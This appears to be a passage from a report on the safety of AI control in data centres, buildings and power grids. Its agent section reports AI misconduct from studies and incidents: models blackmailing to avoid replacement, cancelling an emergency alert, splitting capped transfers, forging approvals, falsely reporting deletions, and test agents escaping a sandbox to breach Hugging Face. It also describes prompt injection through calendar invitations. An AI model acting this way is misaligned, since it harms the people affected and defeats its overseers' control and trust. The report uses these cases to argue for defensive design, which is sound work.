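Even a fallback controller that takes over at once may have no working cooling equipment to control. Chillers and pumps usually have no battery supply, so after a power cut they wait for the generators. In one hypothetical example by Lin and colleagues, the chiller then takes 12 minutes to restart, and the hall would warm by more than 7°C in that time. To cool the hall during the restart, the owner would need about 21 cubic metres of stored chilled water that can warm by 8°C, with pumps and fans on batteries. The engineering firm Cundall says in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that the water returning to the chillers can get so hot that they are difficult to restart, as happened in Sydney.

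An AI that saves energy by letting a hall run warmer can shorten the time available for takeover. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that each degree added to the chiller setpoint saves about 3.5 per cent of chiller power, but a warmer hall starts closer to its temperature limit. In the hypothetical hall, each degree of margin gives 100 seconds. The owner can limit this effect by setting a minimum takeover time, for example by forbidding any setting that would leave less than 150 seconds after a total loss of cooling.

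### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, which AI also did not cause, began with excessive voltage. Alternating current carries reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus. When the voltage gets too high, protection devices disconnect generators. The grid then has less equipment to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises further.

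ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the final sequence of events. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 MW of generation around Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

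At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. Power Magazine explains that they had disconnected some of those reactors only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that reactors could not have replaced the automatic voltage control that certain generators were supposed to provide. That argument also shifts blame to the generators. ENTSO-E found several causes, including Spain's high voltage limit, which left little margin before generators disconnected. On either account, the grid needed automatic voltage control.

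Automatic protection has to match the type of failure. Emergency systems disconnected customers in both countries, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which pushes the voltage up.

People had time to act earlier. The first significant voltage swings came at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. That was the time to decide which generators to keep running and how much margin to leave.

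### People watching a reliable system

The FirstEnergy operators made a common mistake called automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or, as in Ohio, to miss a problem that the system does not flag.

Most experiments on this question come from aviation, laboratories and online tasks, so they apply only roughly to control rooms. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies in which people could not maintain efficient attention for hours. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 people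 supervised automation of varying reliability, and its reliability had no clear effect on how much their minds wandered. An operator may therefore monitor an AI poorly even if it often fails.

People do better at resisting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. They switched to a wrong answer in 4 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the group. Committing to an answer first may have helped, so control rooms could ask operators for their own remedy before showing them the AI's. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a missing warning.

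The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Rejecting an AI's recommendation should therefore be as easy as accepting it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides the best evidence in favour of trained operators. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. When such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker than among online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. A grid operator is more like the experts than the online workers, but may also have watched the same AI succeed for years.

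There is less evidence on the loss of manual skill. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as signs that operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails. Two accidents can't show how fast operators lose their skills or how much practice they need to keep them.

### Drills and manual operation

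Supporters of human control reply that companies can preserve these skills with training, drills and regular periods of manual operation. The Ohio case supports this view. FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting valid data after the alarms failed, and operators could have checked the displays themselves if they had known about the failure. A drill with the alarms secretly switched off would have taught them to be suspicious when no alarms came for a long time.

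Practice helps when operators have minutes to respond, but even a well-practised Spanish operator would not have had time to diagnose the fault and connect a reactor between the first two losses of generation.

Owners can use a simulator to measure whether their staff take over fast enough. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* uses one in which a person oversees the oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature of a space capsule, and takes manual control of any system whose automation fails. In a similar simulator of a chiller plant, the owner could introduce a fault without warning and time the operator's first correct action. The slowest operators' times matter more than the average, because one of them may be on duty when a real fault occurs.

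Periods without the AI need not reduce energy savings much. If the AI saves 10 per cent of a plant's energy and the owner runs the old control sequence one day in 30, the average saving falls to about 9.7 per cent.

### Which actions can wait for approval

Approval works when the total time to detect a problem, decide what to do and have the equipment respond is less than the plant allows, with some margin. The data hall times below are rough, and each owner would need to measure their own.

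| Situation | Time available | What should act |
|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint change in an office | Hours | The AI, with the ordinary schedule as fallback |
| Planned start of a chiller | 15 minutes or more | The AI or BMS, after approval if the owner wants it |
| Hall loses a tenth of its cooling | About half an hour in the example | An operator, with automatic fallback if the temperature keeps rising |
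| Hall loses all cooling | Often under 5 minutes | Automatic fallback, with batteries and stored cold water |
| Liquid-cooled rack loses its coolant flow | About 30 seconds at full load | An automatic spare pump, then throttling |
| Generators need rescheduling for the next hour | 10 minutes or more | An operator, with the AI's advice |
| Grid voltage or frequency starts to collapse | Seconds | Automatic protection suited to that failure |

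A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. Suppose hidden faults disable it once every two years on average, and each test finds any fault so that staff can repair it immediately. The chance that the fallback is broken at a random moment is then about 21 per cent with annual testing, 6 per cent with quarterly testing and 2 per cent with monthly testing. A fallback tested annually would therefore miss even the SIL 1 target of failing on fewer than one demand in ten.

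For an office, testing the takeover once a season is probably enough. A server hall needs a test every month and after any change to the AI, the network or the control software. At least one test a year should take place in hot weather at high load. Grid operators cannot cause a voltage collapse to test their defences, so they have to test the devices separately, simulate the whole sequence, and rehearse the loss of the AI and its alarms in the control room. The experiments on people do not show how often staff should practise, so the interval should depend on how quickly staff respond in drills.

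Each test should let the fallback run the real equipment long enough to show that it can hold the temperature. In the 2022 cooling trials, the old control sequence ran every other day, so a serious fault in it could hardly have gone unnoticed for more than two days.

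## Do language-model agents bring new kinds of misbehaviour?

Taking control away from an AI works only if the AI cannot interfere. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested could change 12 settings and nothing else. It learned to work around a misleading thermometer, but it had no way to raise an alarm threshold, delete a log entry or email the facility manager. A language-model agent with access to the building's software, files and messages could do all three.

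Suppose an agent deletes an overheating alarm from a building management system. It may have mistaken the alarm for a duplicate. It may have followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a message it read. Or it may have been told to keep the number of alarms down and deleted this one even though its operator would have objected. The agent's developer has to prevent each cause in a different way, but the building's owner can prevent the deletion in all three cases by giving the agent no way to delete alarms.

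### What changes when a model gets tools

Models can behave worse when they act than when they only talk. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests with and without a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. None of the requests was meant to trick the models. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to get round the cap. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18 per cent of any group of requests. With the tool, when a request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 85 per cent of cases and Mistral in 76 per cent.

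In one example, a model refused in conversation to move $2,000, but when given the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. An agent that may change a setpoint by one degree without approval could similarly make three one-degree changes in a row. The limit therefore has to cover the total change over a period as well as each step. Both models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still shows that an owner should test an agent with its tools connected, because its answers to questions about the rules may not predict what it does.

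### Honest errors on live systems

Agents have already damaged computer systems without an attacker being involved. In April, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described how a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products. Its count also cannot be converted into a failure rate, because the number of agents in use is unknown.

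None of these cases involved physical equipment. But a plant's schedules, alarm settings and control code are also files and database entries, and nine seconds is too short for an operator to read an alarm.

Agents also misreport their work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Another agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. The paper treats both as part of a wider pattern. A conventional controller can log a command that never arrived, as the field trials showed, but it doesn't write a persuasive account of work it hasn't done. If an agent reports that it has restarted a pump, the operator's screen should show the measured flow beside the report.

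### Instructions planted in ordinary messages

An operator's instructions to a language model and the material the model has to read are both text, so the model can mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants powered by Google's Gemini models by putting instructions in ordinary items such as calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user later asked a routine question about these items, the assistant could follow the instructions and open the windows of a flat, switch on the boiler or operate the lights. An attacker needed only the user's email address. The researchers tested the attacks on their own accounts and devices. They rated the risk from the window attack as critical, because a burglary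 could follow, and the risks from the boiler and lights as high.

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google says it then added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google called the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had used them on the live product. The researchers estimate that their own proposed defences would lower the window risk to medium and the other two to low. They based this estimate on their judgement of how much harder an attack would become, which they did not measure.

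A building agent would read similar material, such as tenants' complaints, repair notes and suppliers' manuals. Supporters value language models partly because they can use this material, so an owner can't just block it. An agent should learn from a complaint that the corner office is cold, and may warm the office within the agent's limits. It should not gain a new task or permission because someone asks for one in a complaint. Nassi and colleagues suggest a rule that software can enforce: once an assistant has read outside material, it cannot start other tools without the user's confirmation.

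*NRT-Bench* (2026) tested a harder case in a simulated nuclear control room. A team of five language-model operators ran the plant while attackers sent them messages over four channels and adapted to the results. Across four leading models tested in turn as the operators, between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of attack sessions ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. These rates apply to a persistent attacker who can reach the operators and see how they respond. The same added safeguards reduced successful attacks on one model and increased them on another, which is another reason to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

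### The blackmail and emergency-alert tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for models taking harmful actions on their own initiative to reach a goal or avoid replacement. The study placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In the main test, a model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

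In another test, closer to building control, an executive was trapped in an overheating server room, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have brought help. The executive's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and included replacing the model. Nolan reports that most of the models would take actions that led to the executive's death.

Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way. It had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real agent could usually raise an objection or find another route. The rates therefore can't be used to predict how often a building agent would do harm. An agent that manages cooling has no need to cancel emergency alerts, so one remedy is to deny it that ability.

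Anthropic later traced much of the problem to its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations without tools. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the reasons for behaving well to the examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks on the company's test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

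A perfect score on a known test is only limited evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

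### Results for the models of 2026

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. In another, a company founder asks an agent to tidy the files in a way that hides a payment to himself. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model.

| Model | Changed the experiment and hid it | Changed it and told the team | Altered records for the founder |
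|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment least but altered the founder's records in almost every run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered most but did fairly well at leaving the records alone. A single safety score would hide this difference. A model that altered the records was obeying a request it should have refused, not pursuing a goal of its own. The equivalent in a building would be a manager asking the agent to remove a temperature violation from the log before an audit.

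In a further simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a security agent, made changes without permission and entered a colleague's name as the approver. After software blocked its attempt to send confidential safety results outside the company, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a post. An agent that can't change a limit might likewise persuade someone to change it, so whoever can change the limit should check the agent's reasons against an independent source.

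Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output included a remark that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 experiment runs. The sample is also small. A model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent in that scenario, at 95 per cent confidence.

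### A test that escaped into real systems

The main real case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, and at one point overloaded it until it failed. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

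The agents were mostly pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, but by means it had forbidden. Reinforcement learning has long produced such shortcuts. OpenAI recalls a program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. The agents in 2026 could go further to find a shortcut than earlier systems could.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A building agent could face an impossible task too, such as keeping a hall below 27°C on a fixed power budget during a heatwave. It needs a permitted way to report that it cannot meet both limits, and its developer should reward it for doing so.

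Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. Messages from other agents, even copies of the same model, therefore have to count as outside text.

People missed several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the tests resumed after engineers repaired the overloaded service, because those in charge of the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing. FirstEnergy's technicians made a similar mistake in 2003 when they restarted a server without asking whether the control room's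 alarms worked.

### Contrived tests and few deployments

Sceptics can point out that the worst results come from invented situations, and that the OpenAI agents had reduced safeguards and a task that consisted of breaking into software. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in that evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. News coverage up to December 2026 also appears to include no case of an operator's own agent disobeying its instructions in a building or control room.

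The last point would carry more weight if many such agents were in service, rather than the few pilots described earlier. With so little experience, we would expect a clean record even if agents failed fairly often.

Tests can also miss problems that appear in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model made for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI says it paused internal use of the model, then resumed limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

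Owners also cannot assume that an agent will fail to understand an unfamiliar plant. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the consultancy Booz Allen had AI models attack industrial systems that were new to them in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and got from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. They had been instructed to attack, so the test does not show whether they would do so unprompted.

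As sceptics rightly point out, nobody can yet say how often a building agent would pursue a goal against its operator's wishes. This uncertainty is a good reason not to ban agents from choosing setpoints, but a weaker reason to let them edit alarms. Agents rarely need to edit alarms to do their job, and preventing them from doing so also protects against mistakes and planted instructions, for which there is better evidence.

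### Keeping limits, alarms and logs out of reach

| Item | What the agent may do | What it must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Read them and propose changes | Edit them, or exceed them through repeated small steps |
| Alarms | Group and explain them | Delete, silence or delay them, or change their thresholds |
| Logs | Read them and add labelled comments | Change or delete the record of its own actions |
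| Text from outsiders or other agents | Use it as information | Take a new task or permission from it |
| Messages to people | Write to named staff under its own name | Contact outsiders or record an approval for someone else |

Agents that sort alarms, such as Honeywell's, may still put the most urgent alarms at the top of the operator's screen under these rules, as long as the full list stays available and safety alarms reach the operator directly.

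The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log and store it on a computer that the agent cannot reach. The log should include blocked attempts. In the simulated bank, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent of the cases that required arithmetic, but the software blocked them, so a log of only completed transfers would have shown no violations.

*TwinGridShield* (2026) notes that an agent's permission to give a command does not show that the command is safe in the grid's present state. A switching operation may be harmless at noon and overload a line at the evening peak, so a separate program has to calculate the effect first. That program needs its own measurements, because a false switch position could otherwise mislead both the agent and its safety check, as with eGridGPT and its digital twin. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that earlier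 tests of grid agents had not corrupted the evidence on which both relied.

A second language model is a poor choice for this check, because a reviewer that shares the agent's aims may excuse what the agent did. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, when it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong verdict in 74 per cent of cases when told that an honest verdict would help train such refusals away, and in 3 per cent when the stated consequence was reversed. Models from other companies were much less affected, but the refusals came from a Claude model and concerned values that Claude models tend to defend.

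Ordinary permissions can also have flaws, as OpenAI's isolated test environment did. The functions that prevent the worst outcomes should therefore run on separate hardware, with no connection that would let the agent change them. A chiller's pressure switch already meets this standard. Before giving an agent control, the owner should have someone use the agent's account to try to change a limit, silence an alarm and delete a log entry, and repeat these tests after every software update.

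Owners also need to decide in advance what happens when an agent tries to cross one of these boundaries. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but a server hall that has lost its cooling may overheat in less than five minutes. In a plant, the first attempt to alter a limit or an alarm should therefore automatically start the fallback controller and remove the agent's ability to send commands. People can investigate afterwards.

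## Where a wrong action would cost most

Precautions need to be stricter where a wrong action could do more harm. Turning down a fan makes an office stuffy, but in a hospital it may let infected air into a corridor. The result is the same whether the command came from a badly trained network, an intruder or a tired engineer.

The table ranks seven settings by how severe the harm would be, how quickly it would happen, whether anyone could undo it and how many sites one fault could affect. The order is a judgement, and it places irreversible harm to people above financial loss.

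| Setting | Worst likely result | Time before harm | Reversible? | Reach of one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | Regional or national blackout | Seconds to minutes | Power returns in hours or days, but some harm is permanent | Millions of customers |
| Smoke control | People trapped in smoke | Minutes | No | One building, during a fire |
| Hospitals and laboratories | Infection or toxic exposure | Minutes | Often not | One site |
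| Homes in extreme heat or cold | Illness or death | Hours | Often not | One home, or every home with the same controller |
| Data centres | Loss of services | Under a minute to half an hour | Mostly | One site, with customers worldwide |
| Distribution network | Local power cut | Minutes to hours | Usually | A neighbourhood |
| Offices | Discomfort and wasted energy | Hours | Yes | One building |

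### Buildings that protect the people inside

If an AI makes the supply air in an office three degrees too warm, people complain, facilities staff correct the setting and the building recovers the same day. A mistake in a home is similarly minor in mild weather, but in a hard frost or a heatwave the loss of heating or cooling can kill a frail person overnight. That person may be asleep or too ill to use the app. A minimum setpoint, like the 17°C in the Indiana trial, does not help if the controller has switched the heating off. The thermostat itself should start the heating when the measured temperature gets too low, even if the network is down.

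Some rooms rely on air pressure to control the spread of infection. Hospital engineers keep an isolation room at a slightly lower pressure than the corridor, so that air flows in when someone opens the door, and an operating theatre at a higher pressure, so that air flows out. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs also use low pressure to contain them. The extract fans run day and night, so an AI rewarded for saving energy might well slow them. Slowing one fan could reverse the airflow while the room temperature stayed normal. Any resulting infections might appear only days later, and staff might not connect them with the fan.

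During a fire, smoke-control fans may blow air into the stairwells to keep smoke out, while others extract smoke from the burning floor. Some of these fans also provide everyday ventilation, so an AI with access to the building management system (BMS) may be able to control them. If it restarted an air handler because a room seemed stuffy, it could spread smoke through the building. Smoke control runs only in fires and tests, so optimising it would save almost no energy, and an owner has little reason to accept the added risk.

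### The cooling failure that stopped CME

The harm from a cooling failure in a data centre depends largely on what the servers do. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted markets run by CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours, although the site never lost power. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. AI did not cause the failure. CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed.

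Trading stopped in gold, oil, interest rates and other markets, and the disruption reached from Tokyo to London. Data centre operators often aim for 99.999 per cent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so a ten-hour outage exceeds the downtime allowed over a century.

CME had a backup site in the New York area but did not switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected a brief outage. An estimate of the repair time can therefore affect the harm from an outage as much as the repair itself. If an AI produces that estimate, it should give a pessimistic figure as well as a likely one, so that the customer can decide whether to switch to a backup site.

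Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that workers switched the towers to cold-weather mode a day before the crisis. A hall can overheat within minutes of losing all cooling, but this mistake took much longer to have its full effect. A fast override doesn't help until someone notices the problem. After a change like this, the plant's control system could compare the water temperature with its expected course and, if the two diverge, alert staff or return to the earlier mode.

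The failure also weakens the case for leaving such work entirely to people. Industry executives said it showed the danger of running a site without basic automatic temperature controls or automation that can override human lapses. Conventional controls could provide both, so the failure supports using automation, but not AI specifically.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres can also endanger the grid that supplies them. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV transmission line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how this led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of data centre load, again with no AI involved.

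The line's controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but each briefly cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The data centres protected their servers by switching to backup power. Many also counted the voltage dips, and such a site typically stays on backup power after three dips in a minute until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

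Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7 per cent above nominal, so the grid was not in danger. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support it. Some later losses have been larger. PJM lists another of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. Utility Dive reports NERC's figures of 1,800 MW for a loss that month, possibly the same event, and 428 MW for another. NERC counted two losses above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

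On 22 July 2026, a correctly cleared fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led large loads totalling about 3,800 MW to disconnect, out of nearly 100,000 MW of total load. It was the largest such loss in PJM's history. The first 2,970 MW to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These figures are preliminary, and the two stages add up to more than the reported total. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such losses occur within seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response. NERC has issued an alert and is developing standards for these loads.

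Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their equipment reacted to a fault in the same way. Each data centre's fallback worked for its own servers, but together they caused a problem for the grid. An AI's fallback could do the same if thousands of sites switched to it at once.

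### One update for two million heat pumps

The Virginia losses are examples of common-mode failure across a fleet, but it can also happen inside a single plant. At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), one failed backup power unit led to the shutdown of all the data centre's chillers and water pumps. There were three sets, so staff did not at first know why they had all stopped. The shared cause can be a configuration file as well as a new program. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports that in November 2025 a faulty file at the internet company Cloudflare took many major websites down for more than three hours.

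Household devices are individually tiny, and grid operators normally benefit from their lack of coordination. Suppose two million heat pumps each draw 2 kW when running, and each runs half the time. Their average load is 2 GW. If they switch on and off independently, the standard deviation of the total is

2 kW × √(2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 MW

Shared weather makes the real variation larger, but a software update that started every idle unit at once would add 2 GW, more than a thousand times the standard deviation.

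If all the heat pumps were idle beforehand, the jump would be 4 GW. That could happen when an update first switches them all off for an hour and then restarts them in cold houses. Continental Europe's grid has to withstand a sudden imbalance of 3 GW in either direction, called the reference incident, as a text approved in January 2025 and published by the Italian energy regulator ARERA (2025) confirms. The 4 GW jump would exceed it by a third, under these assumptions:

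- All two million heat pumps are on the continental grid, and 2 kW is the electricity each draws, not the heat it delivers.
- None is running beforehand. If more than a quarter were already on, the jump would be below 3 GW.
- They start within about 30 seconds, the time in which fast reserves typically respond.
- No other devices cut their consumption at the same moment.

An event larger than the reference incident would not necessarily cause a blackout. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* adopted a new method for sizing fast reserves in December 2025. At a meeting that month, the EU energy regulators' agency ACER explained that the method is meant to raise the reserve above its old value (ENTSO-E, *35rd System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC) Minutes*, 2025), so the reserve may now be larger than 3 GW. If it still ran out, frequency would move more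 than 0.2 Hz from the normal 50 Hz, and ENTSO-E describes further defence plans for that case.

The jump could be more dangerous if it coincided with a dip in grid frequency. On 1 December 2025, frequency dipped by 0.117 Hz. Such dips are most common around 22:00, when market schedules change. Fast reserves respond roughly in proportion to the deviation and are fully used at 0.2 Hz, so a 0.117 Hz dip would leave only about 1.2 GW of a 3 GW reserve to cover a fleet of heat pumps that started at the same moment.

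Devices can switch on or off at the same time without a faulty update. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (2025) found that an internet-connected oven began each burst of heating at the start of a minute when its timer was set. Its clock took the time from the internet, as millions of other clocks do. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) points out that all appliances on one grid are exposed to the same frequency at the same time. AI controllers from competing manufacturers could therefore act simultaneously if they responded to the same frequency or electricity price, even if they shared no software.

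### Simulated attacks through household appliances

Researchers have studied this danger mainly as an attack in which an intruder takes over many appliances. The effect on the grid would be the same if a faulty AI update switched them on or off. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) found in *BlackIoT* that small changes in demand could cause very large blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the exercise in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with a larger grid and a more detailed model of its protection, and found the grid much more robust.

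| Study | Grid modelled | Sudden rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small model of the western US grid | 30% | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer peak of 2008 | 1% (210 MW) | 263 lines fail and 86% of load loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region with over 5,000 connection points | 1% (823 MW) | No protection has to act |
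| Huang and colleagues | Same region | 10% (8,227 MW) | Relays disconnect 5% of load |
| Huang and colleagues | Same region | 30% | Relays disconnect up to 25% of load in places, with no general blackout |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies model what happens after the first overload. Soltan and colleagues assumed that an overloaded line disconnects at once, whereas real relays allow a delay that depends on the size of the overload. Huang and colleagues also included under-frequency relays, which act before the generators disconnect. They argue that a grid that collapses after a 1 per cent rise in demand cannot have met the N−1 rule. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, almost 4 per cent of its peak demand.

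The later study is more convincing for a large, well-protected grid, but it still found harmful effects. Disconnecting 5 per cent of that region's load cuts off customers using about 4 GW. In the 30 per cent case, parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies. In another test, demand rose and then fell sharply, and frequency settled near 61.7 Hz. No generator disconnected immediately, but the study's settings allow generators to stay connected above 61.6 Hz for only 30 seconds.

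Disconnecting customers also cannot help when the problem is a sudden loss of demand, as in Virginia, so an AI that wrongly switches off a fleet may be harder to contain than one that wrongly switches it on.

*MaDIoT 2.0* challenges the reassuring result by simulating an attacker who knows the grid's state and acts when and where it is least stable. A faulty update would not be targeted this way, but heat pumps would be most likely to start together on a very cold morning, when the grid may have little spare capacity.

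### The benefits of moving together

The ability to move many loads at once is also useful. If two million heat pumps ran for an extra hour on a windy night, they could use 4 GWh of electricity, including some that the grid operator might otherwise have told wind farms not to produce. The houses would store part of this energy as heat. An AI might also save energy in each home. If each heat pump used 4,000 kWh a year and the AI saved 10 per cent, as in the better cooling trials, all two million together would save 0.8 TWh a year.

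Appliances can also respond quickly in an emergency. *Distributed Frequency Emergency Control with Coordinated Edge Intelligence* (2020) simulated smart outlets that detect a fall in frequency, estimate how much generation the grid has lost and switch off the least important devices first. In the simulation, they stopped the fall at around 49.5 Hz, the intended limit. This suggests that outlets could use local measurements to start a response without waiting for an operator or a central computer.

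Most of these benefits don't require every device to act in the same second. Spreading the start of the heat pumps over 40 minutes would reduce the rise in load to 100 MW a minute and hardly affect how much wind power they used. Emergency response does need speed, but the devices can react at slightly different frequencies. If two million running heat pumps had switch-off points spread evenly between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz, each fall of 0.01 Hz within that range would switch off about 133 MW of load. Europe has had a similar problem with small generators, many of which had the same disconnection threshold. ENTSO-E warned that this could endanger the whole grid, and several countries changed their connection requirements.

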